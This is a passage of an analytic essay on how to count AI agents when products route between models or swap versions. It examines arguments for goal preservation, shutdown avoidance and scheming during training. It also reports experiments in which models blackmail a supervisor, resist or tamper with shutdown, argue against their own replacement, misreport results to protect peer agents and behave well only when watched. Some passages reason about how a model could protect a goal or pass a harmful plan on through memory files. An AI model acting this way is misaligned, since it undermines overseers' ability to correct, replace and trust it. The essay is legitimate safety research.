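*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) approaches the problem from law. It imagines a user in 2030 who lets an assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of Claude, consults a GPT service and sends out a group of small Qwen models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection, and nobody can say which AI was responsible or how many there were.

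Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identification. Thin identity links each action of an AI to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity sorts AI processes into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can penalise the right unit. They argue that this is worthwhile even if AIs feel nothing, because a system that pursues goals will change its behaviour when a penalty interferes with those goals.

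They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents. If instead each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes and take the punishment while Betty carries on. The law then has to treat them as one agent and punish both.

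In the router case, the fast and reasoning models would be one agent if they shared goals, despite having different weights. If the reasoning model had a goal of its own, the conversation would alternate between two agents. A permanent swap would preserve the agent only if the new version had the old one's goals. Arbel and colleagues write that goals are not reliably tied to a model, an instance or a thread, so identifying any of these is no substitute for checking the goals.

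Identifying an agent by its goals is difficult because someone has to measure the goals before counting the agents. Behaviour alone may not reveal them, since a later model may only be copying an earlier one. The claim "this agent has kept its goals" also becomes true by definition, so one would have to ask instead how long any such agent lasts before a change of model breaks it up.

Arbel and colleagues propose creating thick identity, rather than discovering it, through an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold money and computing power, and every official action would need its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share that certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, since a model with different goals could waste the A-corp's resources. A-corps whose AIs chose badly would tend to run out of money. If this worked,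 a version swap would resemble a company hiring a new manager, and the existing managers would want to test the new model first. But the AIs would need to be able to judge each other's goals, and the difficulty of doing that is part of what makes the original problem hard.

### Which disagreements are real

Chalmers agrees with Beckmann and Butlin about how the potter's router works, but Chalmers's definition implies one conversation partner, while Beckmann and Butlin count two minds. Chalmers gives more weight to persistence through a conversation, and they give more weight to the internal states that produce it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that a new model might in principle recreate very similar states from the text. If experiments showed that new models usually do, the case for counting two minds would be weaker.

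Birch also disagrees with Keeling and Street about whether a partner with a mind persists through the conversation. More facts about servers or routers would not settle this. Anyone who thinks an entity has a mind if its behavior can be predicted from beliefs and desires can accept a character spread over several models as that partner. Those who think a mind needs continuous inner states will probably side with Birch, or with Beckmann and Butlin.

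Most of the other positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Loi asks what users recognise, Zhao and Zhao ask which copy may carry on the work, and Arbel and colleagues ask whom a penalty would deter. For example, the potter could be using one system with one recognisable character, even if two models with different goals take turns within it. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct solution, and mention work that counts language models at different levels for different purposes.

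### What a model is told it is

A developer can also tell a model which of these things it is. In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas and colleagues found that changing the identity a model was given could alter its harmful behaviour about as much as changing its goals. Both changes are edits to the text the model reads, so a company could change how an agent behaves by rewriting the description of what it is, without changing its weights or stated goal.

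This does not show that the description is true because, as Loi points out, a model that adopts a boundary and acts on it has not established where its boundary lies. Statements about identity also don't always have an effect. When Kang and colleagues told agents in a note that their identity had survived a change of model, rule-following barely changed. But they asked agents to remain what they were, whereas Douglas and colleagues varied what the agents were supposed to be.

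In another experiment, Douglas and colleagues tested whether models would keep an identity they had been given. Each model started with one description of what it was, such as its weights or a character. It then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of a set of alternatives. One of the seven descriptions was a version of the weights identity with contradictions added, and models consistently rated it lowest. Douglas and colleagues suggest that a coherent identity makes text easier to predict, so models trained on prediction favour it.

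A follow-up experiment tested whether the contradictory description had scored poorly only because it appeared beside a coherent version of the same identity. It used contradictory versions of all six identities, never showed a model both versions of the same one, and ran 4,200 trials with five models. Every coherent identity still scored higher on average than its contradictory counterpart. Yet models that started with a contradictory identity often favored keeping it, giving it the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

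GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 account for much of this result, since in every set-up they preferred whatever identity they had been given. Grok sometimes criticised the contradictions in other descriptions while calling its own, equally contradictory one consistent. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its own description, though it sometimes explained them away. GPT-5.2 was the only model to prefer a minimal description to all the others. The follow-up reported no margins of error, and a model's rating of an identity may not predict how it would act.

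Still, the differences between models matter for a permanent swap such as ChatGPT's move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, in which custom GPTs kept their instructions. If those instructions described what the assistant was, GPT-4o would probably have fully adopted that description, while GPT-5.2 might have given it less weight.

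## How the arguments about stable goals fare when the model changes

An argument about lasting goals may depend on the same weights remaining in use, on a later model having similar goals, or just on the earlier model having some influence over what the later one does. To assess the argument, we need to know which of these it depends on, but not whether the potter's assistant is one AI or several. People often use the four arguments below to explain why an AI with a bad goal would be hard to correct, and these arguments require the same weights only in special cases.

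### Keeping one's present goals

Goal preservation is one of several "drives" that Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expected in advanced AI systems of any design unless someone deliberately counteracted them. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books. If a malicious arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would not only stop serving its old goal but work against it. So while it still loves books, it has a reason to protect its goals from the arsonist. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes the same argument for what he calls goal-content integrity. With the steps written out, it goes roughly like this:

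1. An agent has a final goal (one it pursues for its own sake) that depends on future events.
2. Those events depend partly on the goals of whatever acts at that time.
3. The agent's goal is more likely to succeed if whatever acts then has the same goal.
4. The agent can do something now that affects which goals the later actor has.
5. So the agent has a reason to keep its present goal in place.

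Bostrom has in mind a single agent that acts both now and later, but the steps of his argument work just as well if a different model acts later. Only premise 4 requires persistence, and influence over a successor is enough to satisfy it. Omohundro's case is close to this, because he was writing about systems that rewrite their own software. If such a system changed its weights, a different model would run afterwards, and the old model would have had good reason to care about the new one's goals.

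A version swap can therefore give a model a reason to protect its goal, which it wouldn't have if nobody were ever going to change it. If the provider is going to replace the potter's model on Monday, and the model has the goal of keeping her workshop open, it has a reason to act before then. It could write in her memory file that she has decided to renew the lease, and its successor would load the file.

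But the model would have to know about Monday's swap, and an ordinary request contains nothing about the provider's plans. The model could only rely on general knowledge, such as what it learned in training about companies replacing their models every few months.

A model has less reason to protect its goal under routing than under a version swap, because it may handle a later message in the same conversation and pursue that goal again. But routing gives it more influence over the model that takes the next message. If a fast model answers first and a reasoning model follows, the reasoning model reads the fast model's replies as part of the conversation history, so the fast model affects it just by answering.

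Bostrom and Omohundro both allow for exceptions to goal stability. According to Bostrom, an agent might change its final goals to win the trust of others who can see them, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent. It might also drop part of a goal that takes too many resources to store. Omohundro adds that, as a deterrent, an agent might commit to retaliating even when doing so harms its own interests. The exception about trust could matter for products, because companies decide which models to keep partly by testing their behavior. A model that could show it had given up an unwanted goal might stay in service longer.

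### Avoiding shutdown

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the argument for shutdown avoidance in order to criticise it. In a shortened form, it says:

1. For many goals and in many situations, an agent improves its chances of achieving its goal by preserving itself.
2. So agents with those goals are likely to try to preserve themselves.
3. So they are likely to avoid shutdown.

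Omohundro's example is a chess robot, which plays no more games once someone turns it off. The argument relies on persistence in Premise 1, which assumes that nobody else will do what the agent would have done. That is true of a lone robot but not of a model that a company replaces with a better one.

Suppose a model's goal is to sell a potter's 100 pots, and it predicts that 80 will sell if it keeps running. If shutting it down means that nobody answers her customers and only 20 pots sell, staying adds 60 sales. If a successor with the same goal would sell 85, staying loses 5 sales, so the model has a reason to accept replacement. If the successor had a different goal and would sell 30, staying adds 50 sales. The result depends on the successor's goals and abilities, regardless of whether it has the same weights.

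A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad explains, leads to a similar result. It concerns an agent that can prevent someone from pressing a shutdown button, leave the button alone, or press it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent, including that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and presses the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. What happens after a press includes whatever the successor does, so an agent that expected a good enough successor would press the button.

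Bostrom wrote in 2012 that software agents can copy themselves and change bodies, so preserving one particular implementation need not matter much to them. He suggested that keeping the same goals might then be a key part of what survival means for them. He imagined a population of such agents as a "functional soup", in which it could make more sense to count agents by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Arbel and colleagues want the law to use a closely related idea, thick identity, which groups AIs by shared goals.

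In a version swap, the argument that a model would resist shutdown to protect its goal is much weaker if the successor shares that goal. If the successor doesn't share it, the argument is as strong as before, but the model could also protect its goal by changing the successor, so the argument again becomes one about preserving goals. Routing doesn't shut a model down in the ordinary sense, because a model that isn't chosen for one message is still answering other people.

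Thorstad has a different objection, which applies even if the model never changes. An agent can have several goals, and premise 1 considers only one at a time. A model that wants to sell pots and also wants to respect the potter's decisions may let her turn it off, even though it would then sell fewer pots. To predict what it will do, we need to know how much weight it gives each goal. Thorstad adds that arguments about human extinction need the premise to hold when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would defeat many goals. He doesn't deny that an AI could resist shutdown in such a case, but he does deny that the usual premises show it would.

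### Goals that refer to the agent itself

The model that welcomed a better successor wanted the pots sold and didn't mind who sold them. By contrast, Arbel and colleagues call a goal indexical if it counts as achieved only when the agent itself achieves it. They write that most human goals are indexical. For example, someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend does it. An AI trained to be helpful might want the user to get help, or it might want to be the one who helps.

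If the potter's model has a goal that counts only the pots it sells itself, the expected count is 80 if it stays and zero if it is replaced, however good the replacement is. Giving the successor the "same" goal doesn't solve this, because that goal would count only the successor's sales. The two models would then have different goals, even though the same sentence describes both.

The two kinds of goal are hard to tell apart in advance. Rewarding a model for finishing a job usually doesn't favour the self-referring kind, because in most training no other model is there to finish the job instead. A model with either goal would behave the same way and earn the same reward, and the difference would appear only when somebody announced a replacement.

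A self-referring goal also depends on which candidate bearer the agent counts as itself. If it identifies with its weights, a version swap is a shutdown, but closing one chat isn't, as long as the goal isn't tied to that chat. If it identifies with a single conversation, closing that conversation is a shutdown, even though the weights keep running elsewhere. If it identifies with the character, it might not object to a version swap, provided the new model could play that character.

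Arbel and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, which the company made partly because models that avoid shutdown pose safety risks. The promise can make a model more willing to accept shutdown only if what is preserved shares the model's goals. If a goal existed only in one conversation, archiving the weights does not preserve it. Archived weights also cannot pursue a goal, such as selling pots, unless somebody runs them.

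The same reasoning applies to a model that copies its weights to an outside computer, which people usually describe as an escape. If the model's goal refers to the original, the copy may count as a separate agent whose success doesn't matter to the original, according to Arbel and colleagues. If the goal depends on a memory file as well as the weights, the copy may not have the goal at all.

### What models do when told they will be replaced

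In experiments, some models have tried to prevent their own shutdown. Thorstad describes a 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4 could read a fictional company's emails and infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon. It tried to blackmail him into cancelling the shutdown.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models a simpler test. While solving a series of maths problems, the models received a message that moving on to the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 managed to continue anyway in 88% to 95% of runs. They had instructions to finish the problems but, at first, no instruction to accept the shutdown.

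Clearer instructions made a large difference. When asked to comply with the shutdown, GPT-5 never resisted, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and Grok 4 in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction said the shutdown took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting completely when told how to let the shutdown happen. The models also stopped completely when told the reason for the shutdown, which was that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more after hearing that.

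By contrast, Arbel and colleagues report that models that already resisted did so more often when Palisade told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. They take this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. The two results are easier to reconcile if the models cared about finishing the maths problems, since a more capable replacement could finish them and a lost only copy could not. But giving a reason also makes an instruction clearer, which alone might explain why the models complied.

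In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told a model that it was the system in use. They showed it its own test scores and those of a slightly better possible successor, and asked which one the operator should choose. Then they gave the same model the same scores with the roles reversed. A model that went only by the scores would give the same answer both times. They counted how often a model voted to keep the old system when cast as the old system, but to install the new one when cast as the new one.

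Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of the scenarios. When they were the system in use, they often raised risks and switching costs that weren't in the prompt, then dismissed these costs when they were the candidate. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better, which left more room for argument.

The model had the same weights in both roles, so it was favouring whichever system the prompt said it was, not its own weights. "Self-preservation" may be too strong a name for this. But the bias fell when Migliarini and colleagues described the successor as a continuation of the model and rose when they described it as a competitor, as one would expect if a successor's relation to the agent matters.

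The rates also differed between neighbouring versions, with GPT-5.1-Chat showing the bias in 20.3% of scenarios and GPT-5.2-Chat in 61.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed it in only 3.5%. A version swap could therefore make a product much more or less likely to argue against the next swap. The rate also varied with the reasoning setting when the weights stayed the same. The small open model gpt-oss-20b showed the bias in 69.8% of scenarios at its lowest setting and 37.9% at its highest.

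Models also protect other models. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, told eight models about their past dealings with another AI agent, then gave them a task that could lead to that agent's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the agent without being asked, for example by misreporting its results or interfering with the shutdown, and in some settings the rate reached 99%. They did this more for agents that had cooperated with them.

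This matters for the shutdown argument because an AI may not have to resist its own shutdown if another AI will resist it instead. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication with five of the models, confirmed that a good relationship increased the protection, but did not confirm how large the effect was. The four models it tested on this point gave similar protection to a human colleague who was about to lose his job, so the effect doesn't seem to be a special loyalty among AIs. In a routed chat, a model also usually can't tell that other models are involved, because the history labels every earlier reply as the assistant's.

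The replication also ran into the problem that a model can change while its product name stays the same. When Potter and colleagues reran Gemini 3 Flash with their set-up unchanged, they got different results from those they had published. The replicators suspect that something had changed behind the interface, but they could not check because Google does not release the weights.

In more ordinary work, such behaviour is rare. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In some tasks, the shortcut was to tamper with the controls for a scheduled shutdown. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. The rate rose by 15.7 percentage points when the approved procedure could not complete the task, but stressing that success was critical had no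 comparable effect. This suggests that the models were mostly trying to finish the tasks.

Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases. That is about 17% of their own runs, compared with roughly 2% for the other eight models, so a router choosing among the ten could change the risk about eightfold. However, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) found no unprompted scheming when Gemini models were given opportunities for it during coding tasks at Google. The models did sometimes scheme or attempt sabotage when the prompt encouraged them to act as independent agents or gave them a hidden goal. The two studies measured different things, since a model can take a forbidden shortcut without planning to deceive anyone.

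Together, these results support the claim that some models sometimes resist shutdown or replacement. They provide much less evidence about whether a lasting goal is the cause. In Palisade's test, clearer instructions removed most of the resistance, which also varied with the model, the wording and the reasoning setting.

### Behaving well in training

A model might also protect its goal by giving its developers no reason to change it. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). The core of the argument is:

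1. During training, a model acquires a goal that its developers did not intend and that reaches beyond the current round of training.
2. The model understands that training will change it if it behaves in ways the developers don't want.
3. Behaving well for now will keep its goal from changing.
4. Later, the model or something else with its goal will have a chance to act on that goal with less risk of correction.
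5. So the model has a reason to behave well during training and differently afterwards.

Premises 3 and 4 assume persistence. For the argument to work, the goal must stay similar from one training update to the next and still be there when the chance comes. The weights can't be what persists, because each update changes them.

Premise 3 is open to doubt. Carlsmith points out that training might keep altering a model's goals even if its behaviour is already perfect. In a comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a reader suggests that once a model always behaves well for strategic reasons, training responds to its goal only through the good behaviour that the goal produces. The goal could then change into whatever simple goal produces that behaviour most reliably. If so, the model would keep its strategy but lose the goal the strategy was meant to protect. This is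 speculation, but it shows that a model could go on pretending without having a stable goal.

There is a little evidence on what happens to an unwanted tendency as training changes a model's weights. The replication of Potter and colleagues' work tested OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, at three stages of its later training. The combined rate of four kinds of misbehaviour on behalf of another AI hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). But copying the other AI's weights to another server fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. Anyone testing only for copying would have concluded that training was solving the problem. These results come from one model, so it is hard to know how general they are.

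Routing bears mainly on premise 4, because the router determines which opportunities reach the model. Suppose Claude Fable 5 had been waiting for someone to ask for help breaking into a computer network. The safety check would probably have sent that request to Opus 4.8, but the same weights might still have received such a request under the name Mythos 5.

A version swap limits how long a model has to act on a goal. DeepSeek, for example, changed the weights behind deepseek-chat about once every ten weeks. A plan to wait a year for an opportunity would therefore fail unless a later version had the same goal. Some updates repeat only the later stages of training, so a goal from the earlier stages could in principle carry over.

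A model also gains little from waiting if it expects to be replaced in ten weeks and doubts that its successor will share its goal. It might act earlier and with less preparation, while its developers are still watching closely and can more easily catch it, or it might never get a good opportunity. Frequent replacement would make patient deception less attractive, although it gives the model more reason to tamper with its successor.

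### A plan in ten steps

The other arguments often rely on a further one, about plans too long for a single reply:

1. Some harmful results require many steps, each of which may look harmless.
2. An agent with a lasting goal can take those steps one after another.
3. Each step follows from the earlier ones, and not just from the user's latest request.
4. So the agent can bring about a result that nobody would have predicted from any single step.

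Premise 3 requires persistence only in that whatever takes the next step must continue the plan. That may be a model with different weights that doesn't share the goal. For example, a second model may save a copy of the potter's customer list just because the history makes this look like the next part of the job.

Suppose a model begins a plan with ten steps, and the router gives that model 80% of all turns, drawing independently each time. Let q be this share and c the chance that another model continues the plan when it gets a turn. If a single missed step ruins the plan, then

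chance of completing the plan = (q + (1 − q) × c)¹⁰.

| How often other models continue the plan | Chance that a given step happens | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Half the time | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.98 | 0.82 |

Even though the first model writes most of the replies, its plan usually fails if the other models don't continue it. The other models' behaviour can matter more than the first model's share of replies. If that share drops to 40% but the others continue the plan nine times in ten, the plan succeeds with probability 0.54. It is less likely to succeed when the share is 80% and the others continue it half the time.

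Nobody has measured c for a plan that a model came up with itself. The handoff experiments give some reason to think it could be high, since models pick up habits from each other's histories and sometimes inherit drift away from an assigned goal. But the next model has to find the plan in the text. If the first model never wrote the plan down, the next one can continue only the steps that look like ordinary work, and if it did, the user or a monitoring system can read the plan too.

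Many products keep one model for a whole conversation, so real routers don't draw a model independently for each turn. If the first model gets 80% of conversations and writes every reply in them, its plan succeeds with probability 0.8 even if no other model would ever help. That is more than seven times the figure in the table, although the model writes the same overall share of turns in both cases.

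Content routing can also make the plan less likely to succeed than the formula with independent draws predicts. Suppose nine of the ten steps are routine and always go to the first model, while one involves hacking and goes to a different model 95% of the time. The first model then gets 90.5% of the turns on average, and the formula gives its plan a 37% chance. If the other model won't help, the actual chance is 5%, because the plan succeeds only when the first model gets the hacking step.

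Each step also affects later ones through the conversation history. If the second model drops the plan and starts on something else, its replies become examples for the models that follow, so even the first model may not return to the plan when its turn comes again. If the second model continues the plan, the third has one more example to follow. The chance c would therefore rise or fall as the conversation went on.

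A missed step may also cause only a delay. If the first model can pick up where it left off, it doesn't need ten turns in a row. With 80% of the turns, it would get at least ten of the first 13 with probability 0.75, even if the other models contributed nothing. It would need a way to find its place, such as the history or a note in a memory file, and the other models would have to not undo its work.

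In a version swap, the new model takes all the remaining turns. Suppose the swap comes after the fourth step of a ten-step plan, and there is a 90% chance that the new version will continue the plan. If the six remaining steps were independent, each with a 90% chance, the plan would have a 53% chance of success. But a version that takes the fifth step will probably take the sixth as well, for the same reasons. If it either continues throughout or stops at once, the chance of success is 90%. Testing a new version on one step of a long task is then quite informative, but it would not be if the steps were independent.

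### Services without a lasting agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned the assumption behind all four arguments. He argued that very capable AI could consist of many services, each of which completes a bounded task. A service that translates a contract, for example, needs no goal that lasts beyond the translation. People could combine such services to do almost anything, including developing better AI, without building a single agent that pursues its own aims across all of them.

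A product with several models behind one name resembles this, since the next job may go to a different model. If the other models never continue a plan, the low figure of 0.11 supports Drexler's argument. Replacing versions every few weeks also helps, since a plan can't depend on a model that no longer runs.

One reply is that a bounded task can still be very long. In the game-building tests by Bai and colleagues, a single model made about a thousand calls to finish one game. Within such a task, the same weights handle every call and each step builds on the last. A thousand calls are more than enough for a ten-step plan. On Drexler's account, the model would still be limited in what it could do after the task ended.

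Several models may also have similar goals because the same company trained them on similar data. A swap between them would then matter less, for the same reason that a model has less motive to avoid shutdown if its successor shares its goals. How similar they are has to be tested, and the results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in Migliarini and colleagues' test are a reason not to assume the answer. Two models could also share a bad tendency that neither company nor customer has noticed. Having many services would then offer little protection, because each might make the same harmful choice without coordination.

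The remaining reply is that a plan can be stored in notes. A model that writes "next, ask her about the lease" in a memory file passes that step on to whichever model loads the file. One task in *Instrumental Choices* gave agents an approved way to hand over unfinished customer support work, but they could also leave hidden notes for later sessions. Shared text can also connect agents that run at the same time. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through a shared message board, although that case involved many instances and not a change of model.

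A system may not even need a plan to keep heading in the same direction. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) simulated a body that moves around a dish with a patch of food in it. A controller with only 20 adjustable numbers steers the body. When that controller expires, a slightly altered copy of a surviving controller takes over, and the body keeps its position and speed. Controllers last longer near food, but none is given the goal of finding it or rewarded for doing so.

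In one version of the simulation, the original controllers kept the body near the food about 3% of the time. Towards the end of 100 lifetimes, the controllers then in place did so between 68% and 86% of the time. The system had acquired a steady direction while replacing every controller many times. In another version, the controllers came to push the body backward constantly, which kept it near the food without sensing anything, a result Shkolnikov had not expected. He concludes that alignment in such systems has to be a property of the continuing system and can't be judged from one model's response.

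The comparison with chatbots is loose. Shkolnikov's controllers were altered copies of earlier ones, whereas a router may choose between models from unrelated families. The simulation also contained no language model. But companies keep and extend what users respond to. GPT-4o became more flattering after OpenAI trained it partly on users' ratings, although probably nobody at the company and no earlier version of the model had flattery as a goal. If users' ratings shaped each new version, the product could keep changing in one direction even though no model lasted long enough to plan it.

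Drexler's objection therefore depends on what passes between the services. A translation service that returns only the finished contract gives the next service little to continue, while an assistant that loads the same memory file and full history into every model gives each one a great deal. The potter could get closer to the translation example by starting a new chat for each job and clearing the memory file, but she would then have to explain her business each time.
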